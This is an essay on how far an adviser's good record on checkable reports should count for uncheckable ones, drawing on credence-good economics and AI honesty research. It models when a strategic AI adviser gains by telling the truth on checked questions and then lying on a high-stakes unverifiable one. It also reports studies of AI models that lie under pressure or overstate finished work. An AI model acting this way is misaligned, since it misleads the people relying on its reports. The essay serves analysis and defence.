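# Credibility Earned on Checkable Reports and Spent on Uncheckable Ones

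## Advisers, principals and claims that cannot be checked

People often rely on advisers who know more than they do, such as doctors, car mechanics, fund managers and, increasingly, AI systems. They can check some of the advice they get, but a good deal of it is uncheckable, and that part may have larger consequences. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, in work on expert services, reputation and communication between parties whose interests differ. AI safety researchers took it up later, because developers want to give AI systems work whose results no person can readily verify. The practical question in both fields is how much an adviser's good record on checkable advice should count in favour of the advice that cannot be checked.

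In economics, the *adviser* is the party that knows more and makes reports, and the *principal* is the party that receives them and decides what to do. The adviser may be a person, a firm or an AI system.

### Twenty questions and a dam

Suppose a small water company (the principal) uses an AI system as its adviser. Over a few months, the company asks it twenty questions, such as how much electricity pump 3 used in March, whether the new billing program rounds correctly, and which of two valves will fail a pressure test. Staff check every answer, and all twenty are right. A wrong answer to any one question would have cost about $10,000.

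Then the company asks whether its old dam will stand for another thirty years without strengthening. The adviser answers yes. Strengthening would cost $10 million, and a collapse would cost $200 million. The board votes next month, but a proper survey, with drilling into the dam's core, takes a year.

The *stakes* of a decision are what the principal can lose if the advice is false. The stakes on the dam are a thousand times those of the first twenty questions combined. The valve answer was a *checkable claim* because the company could find out whether it was true, at acceptable cost, in time to act on the result. The dam answer is an *uncheckable claim* for this board with this deadline, but a company with a year to spare and money for drilling could check much of it.

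### What talk is worth when it costs nothing

The adviser's "yes" is *cheap talk*, a statement that is free to make and binds nobody. Farrell and Rabin (1996) show in *Cheap Talk* that such statements can still be informative. In their example, an employer has a demanding job, which suits an able person, and an undemanding one, which suits a less able person. Only the applicant, Sally, knows which she is. If she would be miserable in the wrong job, she tells the truth and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it either way, she will say "My ability is high" whether or not it is true, and the employer learns nothing. On Farrell and Rabin's numbers, with even odds on her ability, the employer does best to give her the undemanding job. An able Sally therefore loses too, because she cannot convince the employer that she is able.

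*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses the case between these extremes, where the two parties' interests overlap but are not identical. The better-informed party can then credibly report a range but not an exact value, and the range widens as their interests diverge.

The dam could be like either of Sally's situations. The adviser may gain whenever the company leaves the dam alone, because its developer takes a share of the savings or because its training rewarded advice that clients liked to hear. It would then answer yes whatever the dam's condition. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the general result that if the sender always wants the same action from the receiver, no message is informative in any equilibrium.

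But the board does not know whether its adviser has such a motive, which is why the twenty answers matter. Economists model this doubt with two types of adviser. An *honest type* always reports what it believes. A *strategic type* does so only when this serves its own aims, which may be most of the time, so it could easily have given the same twenty answers. *Reputation* is the principal's current belief about which type the adviser is and how able it is. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models how an adviser builds up such a belief by providing accurate and valuable information, and when the adviser gains by exploiting it.

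Four quantities describe the strategic type's position:

- The *temptation*, written g, is what the adviser gains at once from one successful lie.
- The *detection probability*, d, is the chance that someone discovers the lie and traces it to the adviser.
- The *discount factor*, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that the adviser gives to the next period relative to this one. An adviser that expects its replacement soon has a low δ.
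- The *continuation value* is what the adviser expects to gain from being trusted in future, valued today.

If trust brings the adviser v in every future period, the continuation value is δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1−δ). With v equal to 1, the future is worth 9 when δ is 0.9 and 1 when δ is 0.5. When δ is close to 1, a small change in patience changes this value a lot.

On the pump and valve questions, g was tiny and d was close to 1, but on the dam question g may be large and d is low for years. The same adviser, whatever its type, therefore faces quite different incentives on the two kinds of question.

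### Sorting claims

"Uncheckable" covers several situations that call for different remedies. A principal can sort a claim by asking four questions in order and stopping at the first yes.

1. Can we settle this now, at a price we would pay without much thought?
2. Will events settle it anyway, whatever we decide?
3. Could somebody settle it before we act, if we spent far more than such a decision normally justifies?
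4. Would acting on the advice settle it?

A claim that gets four noes is never checkable.

| When the principal can check | Everyday claim | Claim from an AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Now | This tyre's tread is below the legal depth | This program gives the right output on these test cases |
| Later | It will rain on Saturday | Your sales will fall next quarter |
| Only at great expense | You need a filling | None of these 3,000 papers reports the side effect |
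| Only by following the advice | This new drug will not harm patients | This more advanced AI system is safe to deploy |
| Never | Your old brake shoes had to go | The plan you rejected would have failed |

Claims in the "later" row are strictly checkable only if the answer arrives before the decision. An answer that arrives afterwards cannot change the decision, but it still adds to the adviser's record.

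A study of Swiss dentists shows what "great expense" can involve. In *Credence goods in the literature*, Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) describe how researchers sent one patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists, 50 of whom (27.8 percent) recommended some. This gave the researchers an error rate for the profession, but a patient with only one dentist's opinion still would not know whether to accept the recommended treatment.

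The fourth row is a particular problem for AI. Charlie Griffin of the UK AI Security Institute calls such tasks "unsafe to verify". Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Giving a drug to patients tests it directly, but if the drug fails, the patient is already dead. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the results may not match what happens in a body. The direct test of a dangerous AI system is to deploy it, and no developer can count on a second attempt.

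The dam also belongs here because of the board's deadline. If the company takes the advice and leaves the dam alone, it will eventually learn whether the claim was right, and it will bear the loss if the claim was wrong. If the adviser had said "strengthen it" and the company had done so, nobody would learn whether the old dam would have held. The same question can therefore belong in different rows depending on the adviser's answer.

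Winand Emons's *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives a textbook example of the last row: brake shoes that a mechanic changes too early work just as well as if the old ones had been faulty. Whether the claim can be checked also depends on who holds the evidence. A driver who got the old shoes back could show them to another mechanic. If the first mechanic, who is the adviser here, throws them away, the claim moves from "expensive" to "never".

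### The car mechanic

Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, gave this kind of purchase its name, the *credence good*. Economists already had a classification of goods by when the buyer learns their quality, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, illustrate with clothes and wine. A buyer can inspect clothes before paying, and finds out about wine by drinking it. With a credence good even consumption leaves the question open. The customer can judge afterwards whether a repair was sufficient, as Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, put it, but has no way to assess whether it was necessary. (Some economists use the term more loosely, for any quality that is expensive to judge even after purchase, such as whether a farm grew its vegetables organically.)

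If a car's leaking cooler needs replacing and the mechanic replaces only the gasket, the leak comes back within days. Economists call this undertreatment. Fitting a new cooler when a new gasket would have been enough is overtreatment, and fitting the gasket but billing for a cooler is overcharging. Customers who are overtreated or overcharged drive away happy.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, analyze how a mechanic's cheating changes with what the customer can check. If she pays only when the car runs, undertreatment stops, and a mechanic who wants to cheat does the cheap repair and bills for the expensive one. He has no reason to overtreat, since the extra parts would cost him money. If she also gets the replaced parts back but cannot tell a sound part from a worn one, he can no longer bill for work he did not do, so he replaces sound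 parts if the expensive repair earns him more. Checking one dimension of the advice has shifted the cheating to another, and a principal who looks only at the checked dimension will see an improvement.

One remedy is to remove the motive for a false diagnosis by setting prices so that the mechanic earns the same profit on a gasket as on a cooler. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that competition alone can produce such prices, but the conditions are demanding: customers must be alike, the mechanic who makes the diagnosis must also do the repair, and the customer must be able to verify what the mechanic did.

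A Swiss study suggests that this cheating also happens outside the model. The average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Some of that gap could reflect differences in health, but it is also what one would expect if surgeons recommend more operations to patients who cannot second-guess them.

AI systems are starting to take on the mechanic's role. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) treats automated financial, medical and tax services as credence goods and simulates markets in which language models act as both experts and customers. A coding assistant that finds a fault in a program and offers to fix it combines diagnosis and repair, as a garage does.

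### Questions without an agreed test

So far the obstacles to checking have been cost, time and lost evidence. Another is that, for some questions, nobody can say exactly what a correct answer would look like. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum. *Crisp tasks*, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. *Fuzzy tasks* lack such criteria, but many are still easy to judge. People recognise a picture of a bus at a glance, for example, even though they struggle to define what makes it one. Checking is harder for *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. The paper's example is the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without supporting evidence, until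 experiment and then relativity forced them to give it up.

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) similarly divides research by how people evaluate it. Sometimes they watch whether a number improves. In ordinary science they test predictions and check the mathematics. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, they mostly have to judge the work by thinking about it, and people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement that way.

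This spectrum cuts across the five rows of the table. Whether the dam will stand for thirty years is a crisp question, but the board cannot check the answer by next month. The bus example is fuzzy, yet anyone can check it. Fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise are especially dangerous for a principal who keeps score, because the principal can follow every step of checking an answer without finding out whether it is right. Suppose one of the company's twenty questions had been "What is the best maintenance strategy for the next decade?" and the managers had marked the answer correct because they found it persuasive. That entry in the record would measure their approval, but it would look the same as the entry for the valve.

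### Deceived or mistaken

If the dam collapses in its sixth year, the adviser may have believed the dam was weak and reported the opposite. Or it may have believed its report and been wrong, with nobody able to notice the error.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test for language models around this difference. They define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief, made with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. A model is inaccurate if the belief itself is false. The researchers first pressure the model to make a false statement about some fact, then ask about the same fact several times in neutral terms. They take consistent answers as the model's belief and compare that belief with the earlier statement. Across 27 models available by early 2025, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation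 of 0.87) and were, if anything, less honest under pressure (−0.60). Those models are now old, so the figures are no guide to current systems, but they do show that more accurate models are not necessarily more honest.

An advantage of comparing the adviser's statement with its belief is that, in principle, this requires no knowledge of the truth. An engineer could catch the adviser lying about the dam without knowing anything about dams. But the method works only if the neutral question draws out the adviser's real belief, and a strategic adviser that understood the test would give the same false answer both times.

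*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) defines deception by behaviour. A response is deceptive if it systematically misleads in the service of some aim other than informing the user truthfully, so ordinary errors do not count. The paper also distinguishes how likely a model rates its answer to be true from how firmly it would defend it. For deceptive answers, the second rating was often higher than the first. When readers were shown pairs of deceptive answers, they said they would sooner follow the more firmly held one in 78 percent of comparisons. So a confident "yes" about the dam should reassure the board very little.

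Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by Ryan Greenblatt, describes AI systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not, mostly on larger tasks and those that a program cannot easily check. It is often unclear whether such a system believes its own report, but the principal is misled either way.

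The difference matters a great deal when choosing a remedy. Arguments about reputation assume an adviser that deceives, or would deceive if it gained by it. Temptation, detection and continuation value all bear on the choice to deceive. An adviser that is sincerely wrong about the dam isn't making that choice, so the prospect of future work will not correct its error. The argument that rewarding measurable results draws effort away from everything else assumes only that the agent responds to rewards, and it can hold even if nobody lies. The worry about training on checkable answers doesn't require a deceiver either, although such training might produce one. Bowkis and colleagues set deliberate sabotage aside and still expect serious errors that nobody detects.

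Protective measures are harder to sort into those that work against lies and those that work against mistakes. A random audit can expose either, but it deters only an adviser with something to lose from exposure. Tying the claim about the dam to a testable consequence, such as a prediction about seepage over the next few weeks, can also catch both, provided the adviser has not chosen a prediction that would come true even if the claim were false. Limiting the stakes depends least on the adviser's motives. If the board keeps the reservoir half full for the first few years, a collapse does less damage whether the adviser lied or was wrong.

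## What a good record on checkable questions shows

The water company's board has twenty answers that its staff have confirmed and one that nobody can confirm in time. How much the twenty should count toward trusting the other one depends on how likely a strategic adviser was to give the same twenty answers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives the exact relationship.

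### Belief in honesty

Suppose that before the first question the board thinks its adviser is honest with probability p and strategic with probability 1 − p. Assume for now that either type would know all the answers. An honest adviser is then certain to give n true reports in a row. A strategic adviser tells the truth on each checkable question with probability q, so its chance of giving n true reports is qⁿ. Bayes' rule divides the probability of an honest adviser with a clean record by the probability of a clean record from either type:

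belief in honesty after n true reports = p / (p + (1 − p)qⁿ)

If the board starts at even odds (p = 0.5), the result depends heavily on q.

| Chance q that a strategic adviser tells the truth on a checkable question | Belief in honesty after 20 true reports | True reports needed for a belief of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | above 0.999 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 28 |
| 0.99 | 0.55 | 293 |
| 1 | 0.5 | no number is enough |

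A good record is evidence of honesty only to the extent that a strategic adviser would have behaved differently. A strategic adviser had little reason to lie on the pump and valve questions, since a lie would have gained it almost nothing and staff would have caught it. So q is close to 1, and after twenty right answers the board should be about as unsure of its adviser's honesty as it was before.

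The board doesn't know q. Suppose it thinks a strategic adviser is equally likely to be careful (q = 1) or careless (q = 0.9). Twenty true reports raise its belief that the adviser is honest to 0.64. Further true reports can't raise it above two thirds, because they are evidence only against a careless strategic adviser.

This affects whether the board should strengthen the dam. Suppose the board initially thought the dam had a 70 percent chance of standing for thirty years. An honest adviser who knows the answer says yes only if the dam will stand, while a strategic one says yes regardless. If the board puts the probability that the adviser is honest at 0.89, a "yes" cuts the chance of a collapse from 30 percent to 4.4 percent. The expected loss is then about $8.9 million, slightly less than the $10 million cost of strengthening, so the board should leave the dam alone. If that probability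 is still 0.5, the chance of a collapse falls only to 17.6 percent. The expected loss is then about $35 million, so the board should strengthen the dam. The twenty answers are identical in both cases, so the board can't use them to choose a value of q.

### Belief in ability

The record is much better evidence that the adviser is competent. Suppose an able adviser that is trying to answer correctly succeeds 95 percent of the time and a less able one 70 percent of the time. The able adviser has a 36 percent chance of answering all twenty questions correctly, and the less able one has a 0.08 percent chance. A board that started at even odds should be 99.8 percent sure that its adviser is able. This holds even when q is 1, because a strategic adviser that wants to look honest still has to know the answers.

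Suppose the board starts with a 25 percent chance on each combination of honest or strategic with able or less able, and q is 1. After twenty right answers, "honest and able" and "strategic and able" each have a probability of 49.9 percent. The good record has nearly doubled the probability that the adviser is both strategic and able, which is the type the board should fear most.

Ability makes an honest adviser's answer about the dam more likely to be right, but it makes a strategic adviser more dangerous. A less able strategic adviser might misread the dam's condition and tell the truth by accident, or defend its lie with an argument that a junior engineer could refute. An able one knows whether the dam is weak and which claims the board can't check, and it can write a convincing report either way. Its good record also makes the board more willing to act on that report.

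### When a record carries over

A record on pumps can still be good evidence about dams if, among other things, honesty is a stable trait, so that an adviser who is honest about pumps will also be honest about dams. The formula assumes this when it divides advisers into types. The record must also distinguish the types, which it cannot do if q is 1.

One reason to doubt the assumption is that an adviser may report honestly while little depends on the answer, then shade its reports once it has an interest in them. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. This does not directly test whether one person's honesty varies, because the comparison is between different groups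 of researchers and companies may have funded studies of their more promising drugs. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a profession's general standards determine what its members report when money is involved.

A good record on checked answers can be evidence about unchecked ones even if the adviser has no stable trait, as long as it cannot tell which answers the principal will check. It then has to treat checkable and uncheckable questions alike, so the checked answers are a fair sample of the rest. But an adviser that lies on one question in ten still has a 12 percent chance of passing twenty checks, and one that lies on one question in a hundred has an 82 percent chance. Twenty clean checks are therefore decent evidence against frequent lying, but they do little to rule out a rare lie, and a single lie about the dam is enough to do harm.

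The water company doesn't meet this condition anyway. Anyone can see that staff can read the meter on pump 3 but nobody can drill into the dam's core by next month. Unpredictable checks would help only if the company could sometimes check a question like the one about the dam. An adviser can also recognize the dam question by its size, without knowing anything about the company's checks.

Inferring the adviser's ability on uncheckable questions from a good record on checkable ones requires a separate assumption, that both take similar skill. Reading a pump's electricity use from a log and predicting how an old dam will age draw on different knowledge, so success at one is weak evidence of skill at the other. The board's 99.8 percent belief in the adviser's ability therefore applies only to questions like the first twenty.

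### How a novice can score an expert

Goldman's paper is the standard philosophical treatment of how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by others in the field (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these, but scoring an expert's past answers seems to require knowing the right answers, which a novice by definition doesn't.

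Goldman's solution is that whether a novice can judge a statement depends on the novice's time and place. A statement is *esoteric* if only experts can tell whether it is true, and *exoteric* if novices can tell too. The same statement can change from one to the other. In 2001 few people could work out whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. Similarly, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can still notice that it runs again after the repairer's visit. If an expert's claims repeatedly turn out to be right once they become exoteric, the novice can infer that the expert has some special knowledge or method, even though the novice lacks it.

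Luck is unlikely to explain a correct answer when there are many possible answers. A doctor who names an effective medicine has picked it from tens of thousands, and the engineers who landed a spacecraft on the moon chose one sequence of steps out of an indefinite number. Goldman's examples are therefore stronger evidence against luck than the company's valve question, which a coin toss would get right half the time. Experts with proven records also train other people and can vouch for colleagues, so a novice who has verified a few experts has some reason to trust many more.

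For the board, the main objection is that all this establishes only expertise. Repeated success shows that the repairer knows about air conditioners, but not that they will be candid about whether this one needed a new compressor. Goldman deals with lying separately, under interests and biases. When two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, that person loses credibility. This is little help to a board with a single adviser whose interests it can't see.

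A novice can also score only the claims that eventually become exoteric, and these may differ systematically from the ones that matter. In the previous section's terms, the record leaves out "never" claims, so a mechanic could be superb at fixing leaks and dishonest about every brake shoe. Deciding which past successes are relevant to a new question can itself take expertise. For example, it takes an engineer to judge whether predicting valve failures has much in common with predicting dam failures.

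Goldman accepts that the method often isn't available. A juror can't leave the courtroom to look up how often each expert witness has been right. Asking more experts may not help much either, because what matters is whether they reach their views independently. Goldman uses Bayes' rule to show that if a second expert is just as likely to follow the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right, the second opinion adds nothing. As with q = 1, evidence that is equally likely whether a claim is true or false should not change anyone's belief in it. If a board put the dam question to a second copy of the same AI system and got another "yes", that should reassure the board very little.

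### What people do with a record

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how an adviser's record affects the people it advises. Participants answered thirty questions with two options each, mostly on physics, probability and logic, such as whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth shrunk to the same size is smoother. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

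The experimenters told the adviser which answer to argue for. Over the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time, or always wrong. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the experimenters measured trust by how often it persuaded the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

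| Experiment | Participants deciding | Told the right answers? | Won over by an adviser with an accurate record | Half-accurate record | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversations | 106 students | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, conversations | 97 students | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | 140 adults | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
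| 4, human adviser | 123 adults | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

The rates in experiment 3 are lower because participants were harder to persuade on the last question. In the first two experiments, that question was one they felt unsure about. In experiment 3, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 percent on average), so the adviser was always arguing for a wrong answer. The other 217 students in that experiment saw only a one-line hint from the AI system, which persuaded far fewer of them.

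People who learned the right answers adjusted to the adviser's record. Without that feedback, there was no detectable difference in persuasiveness between an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four and one that had been right every time. The gap between 38 and 48 percent is small enough to be chance.

The important cases for the board, though, are those in which an accurate adviser finally argued for something false. In experiment 1 this happened to 24 people, and the adviser persuaded 96 percent of them. In experiment 3, 67 percent of those who had seen the adviser's accuracy confirmed gave up a correct answer they had been nearly certain of, compared with 38 percent of those whose adviser had been just as accurate but who had never had this confirmed. That comparison was not one of the study's planned tests, and each group had only about fifty people. It suggests that feedback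 protects people from advisers with bad records but makes them more likely to believe a lie from an adviser with a good one.

Trust also started high, which corresponds to a high initial p in the formula. In experiment 4, the AI adviser won 83 percent of the first-round disagreements, before it had any record. An accurate record raised this only to 90 percent, an increase that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly lose trust in AI advisers after seeing errors, and seldom build it up from a low starting point.

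Participants also could not tell error from deceit. In experiment 1, those with the always-wrong adviser rated "it made mistakes" at 5.7 out of 7 and "someone instructed it to mislead" at 5.9. They rated its reliability at only 2.5, but 61 percent still took its final advice.

The participants earned nothing for right answers and had only five short conversations, so people with money or a dam at stake might be more careful. The design also omits the step that matters most here, from questions with feedback to a different kind of question without it. The fifth question was of the same kind as the first four and had a definite answer, which participants in the feedback groups learned moments after deciding. Those without feedback had no confirmed record to go on. The board has feedback on twenty questions but none on the next one, which is of a different kind.

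Even without feedback, people can sometimes tell which advisers are more accurate. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2019), 46 volunteers judged which of two briefly shown boxes held more dots, then heard an adviser's opinion. They came to value the more accurate advisers whether or not they learned the right answers. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people use their own confidence as a substitute for feedback, so that they see an adviser who contradicts them when they are sure as probably unreliable. Participants in the study by Jones and colleagues could not judge the adviser this way, because they were wrong on half of the early questions, however confident they felt, and the adviser agreed with them exactly half the time.

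Using agreement in this way works if the adviser's errors are independent of one's own. If a person is right 70 percent of the time, an independent adviser who is right 80 percent of the time will agree with that person on 62 percent of questions. A flatterer who repeats the person's opinion will agree on every question but be right only 70 percent of the time. Pescetelli and Yeung predicted and found that trust was distorted in this way when advisers shared the participants' errors.

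### From familiar subjects to difficult ones

Some experiments are closer to the board's problem because the subject changes. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with one simulated AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures, where it was right 30, 60 and 90 percent of the time respectively. People who ended one task rating its accuracy 10 points higher began the next task expecting it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate. The researchers count any carry-over as a mistake, which seems too strict, since performance on one task is some evidence about the system as a whole. But all three tasks came with feedback, so people could correct a wrong expectation, and the board gets no such feedback about the dam.

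In a much smaller study, *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), twenty students used a single AI agent for five tasks. They trusted it least with email, where they strongly preferred to approve its actions. They seem to have responded to whether they could undo an action. That instinct would help the board, but it differs from noticing that a claim is uncheckable.

The closest test is a study of financial advice, *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation* (Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, 2014), in which 1,274 Australians watched videos of two actors playing financial advisers who gave opposite recommendations on four topics. Earlier testing had shown that most people could recognise good advice on two of these, paying off credit card debt and merging retirement accounts. The other two, fund fees and spreading investments, were harder. When an easy topic came first, participants rated advisers who were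 right only on the two easy topics as highly for trustworthiness and competence as those who were right on all four. Advisers who were right only on the two hard topics did worse than everyone except those who were always wrong.

The two advisers look the same to a client who can't judge the hard topics, so equal ratings are not in themselves irrational. The mistake would be to rely on the advice on the hard topics because the advice on the easy ones was good. The order of the topics also mattered, though it should not have, because the formula gives a true report the same weight whenever it comes. *First Impressions Matter*, the published version of the study, reports that people more often follow advisers who give good advice before bad.

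The hard topics were not strictly uncheckable, since participants chose the good advice 83 percent of the time overall. Hazel Bateman, one of the researchers, points out in UNSW BusinessThink's *Financial advice* that they showed such manipulation is possible, but not that advisers practise it. There is some evidence from real consultations that clients trust advisers more than they should. Agnew and colleagues cite an exercise by Australia's financial regulator in which over 80 percent of consumers trusted the adviser they had met, but 5 percent had received advice that was objectively rated as good.

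In a follow-up paper, *Learning and Confirmation Bias* (2018), Agnew, Bateman and colleagues asked what people do with advice they cannot judge. A rational client ignores such advice when rating the adviser. A client with *confirmation bias* counts it as good if she already thinks the adviser is probably good, and as bad if she thinks the adviser is probably bad. Suppose a good adviser gives good advice three quarters of the time, a bad one does so a quarter of the time, and the client initially thinks her adviser is equally likely to be either. After one clearly good recommendation, she puts the probability that the adviser is good at 0.75. If she can't judge the next three recommendations, a rational client stays at 0.75. A biased client counts all three as good, whatever their actual quality, and ends at 0.99.

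Almost two thirds of participants made choices that fit the biased pattern. If the water company's managers think the same way, they will count the adviser's "yes" about the dam as a twenty-first right answer and find the next uncheckable claim easier to believe.

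## When deception pays an adviser

So far the board has had to guess q, the chance that a strategic adviser tells the truth on a checkable question. In Sobel's model of credibility, the adviser chooses q by weighing what they would gain from a lie now against what they would lose later.

### Friends and enemies

Sobel's adviser is either a friend, who wants what the principal wants and reports truthfully, or an enemy, who gains whatever the principal loses. In each period the adviser learns a fact that the principal needs and makes a report, which may be false. The principal acts on the report and then finds out the truth, so a false report permanently exposes an enemy. Some decisions matter more than others. While the decisions are small, an enemy does best to report truthfully, because a lie would destroy credibility that it could use later. It lies once a decision is worth more to it than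 its future credibility.

Suppose there are only two questions, with stakes of 1 and 5. The principal believes the adviser until it catches the adviser lying. An enemy adviser gains a question's stake if the principal believes its lie on that question, and gains nothing otherwise.

| Order of the questions | Enemy lies on the first question | Enemy tells the truth first, then lies |
|---|---|---|
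| Small, then large | 1 | 5 |
| Large, then small | 5 | 1 |

The enemy lies on the large question in either order. If the principal asks the small question first, the answer doesn't reveal whether the adviser is a friend or an enemy, since both answer it truthfully. Asking the large question first exposes an enemy, but only after the principal has lost 5.

Discounting changes this only for a very impatient adviser. An enemy who must wait one period for the large question values it at 5δ, and so takes the small gain immediately only if δ is below 0.2. Patience therefore makes an enemy harder to spot, even though it is usually a reason to expect good behaviour from an adviser.

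The principal in this example is too trusting. Anyone who understood the enemy's plan would doubt the last answer, even if all the earlier ones were true. Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, work through a case in which both sides know the end is coming. A board fills a post for five terms. A dull candidate is worth 0.5 to the board each term. An able candidate is worth 1 if he follows the board's policy and 0 if he follows his own. The board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that he shares its views. If it were filling the post for only one term, the board would hire the dull candidate.

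The board hires the able candidate for at least the first four of five terms. If he secretly disagrees with the board, he still follows its policy for three terms because he wants to keep the post. In the fourth term he follows it with probability one half, and in the fifth he does as he likes. After three terms of good behaviour, the board still puts the probability that he shares its views at one third, because he would have followed the policy whether or not he agreed with it. That probability rises to one half only if he also follows the policy in the fourth term, when he might have broken with it if he disagreed.

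With these numbers, the board gets about 4.2 on average over the five terms, compared with 2.5 from the dull candidate, so it can make sense to employ an adviser it suspects. But this board knows exactly when he will be tempted to deceive it, and by the last term it is no longer keen to hire him. The water company can see that the dam matters more than the pumps, but it doesn't know what its adviser would gain from lying about either.

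### The condition for honesty

Most advisers don't know which question will be their last. Suppose instead that the relationship has no fixed end, that being trusted is worth v to the adviser in every period, and that discovery of a lie ends trust permanently. An adviser that tells the truth today keeps its continuation value, δv/(1−δ). If it lies, it gains g at once and keeps the continuation value only if nobody discovers the lie, which has probability 1 − d. Lying therefore pays when

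g + (1 − d) × δv/(1−δ) > δv/(1−δ)

Subtracting the second term from both sides gives the condition under which lying does not pay:

g ≤ dδv/(1−δ)

The limit is the same for an adviser that plans to lie in every period, because both the gains and the risks recur. With v equal to 1, the largest temptation that an adviser will resist is:

| Detection probability d | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
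| 1 | 1 | 9 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Patience, however great, does not deter an adviser from telling a lie that cannot be discovered. A principal can raise the continuation value by offering a longer contract, better pay or more work, but the adviser risks none of that value by telling such a lie.

Suppose the developer of the water company's AI system makes a profit of $50,000 a year from the contract and has a δ of 0.9, so that its future business is worth $450,000. A lie about pump 3 that gained the developer $100 would not be worth the risk. Now suppose the developer gets one percent of the $10 million that the company saves by not strengthening the dam, so that lying would gain it $100,000. If d is 0.1, the expected cost of lying is only $45,000, so a strategic adviser says the dam is sound. To deter the lie, d would have to be at least about 0.22.

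A d of 0.1 may be too high. The adviser loses something by lying about the dam only if it fails while the adviser still works for the company, and an inquiry concludes that the adviser knew it was weak rather than blaming a flood. Delay weakens the deterrent further. If discovery comes k periods after the lie, the limit becomes dδᵏv/(1−δ). With v at 1 and δ at 0.9, a lie that is certain to come out is worth telling for any gain above 9 if discovery takes one year, and for any gain above 1.2 if it takes twenty.

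All this assumes that the adviser has a future and values it, which is not obviously true of an AI system. If it does, a principal can also use the condition to calculate the largest stake it should entrust to the adviser.

### Honest error as cover

In Sobel's model, a single false report exposes an enemy because a friend never makes a mistake. Benabou and Laroque (1992) drop that assumption in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*. They study insiders whose announcements can move asset prices. The insiders' information is good but imperfect, so even an honest insider is sometimes wrong. A dishonest one can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out."

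Suppose an honest adviser is right 80 percent of the time. A strategic adviser with the same information half the time reports the opposite of what it believes, so it is right 50 percent of the time. A principal who initially thinks the adviser is equally likely to be honest or strategic lowers its belief in the adviser's honesty to 29 percent after one false report. Two correct reports bring that belief back to just over 50 percent, so a strategic adviser can regain the trust it lost by lying and then lie again.

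If honest advisers were right 99 percent of the time, one false report would lower the belief that an adviser is honest to 2 percent, and it would take six correct reports to restore it. So a false report is stronger evidence of dishonesty when the adviser is known to be able, but only if the truth comes out. The truth about the dam won't come out for years, so until then the adviser's ability doesn't help expose a lie about it.

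Benabou and Laroque conclude that where truthfulness is hard to verify, regulators may need to restrict trading by insiders. Such restrictions lower g rather than raising d. The water company could also lower g by refusing to pay the developer a share of the savings. This would be easy to do, but it would not remove a motive that came from the system's training.

### A threat that the principal may not carry out

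The honesty condition also assumes that a discovered lie ends trust for ever. But a principal with no other source of information harms itself by carrying out that threat. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2026), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, have in mind a minister and a senior official whom the minister cannot dismiss. The minister might threaten never to listen to the official again after one lie, but once the official had lied, both would be better off if they agreed to start afresh. The official can foresee this, so the threat is a much weaker deterrent.

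They prove that if the two can always renegotiate in this way, the minister cannot get close to the result that the permanent threat would have produced. The official can still tell the truth, but in return the minister has to act partly as the official would like. This holds even though the truth comes out after every decision in their model, which is a far better position than the water company's.

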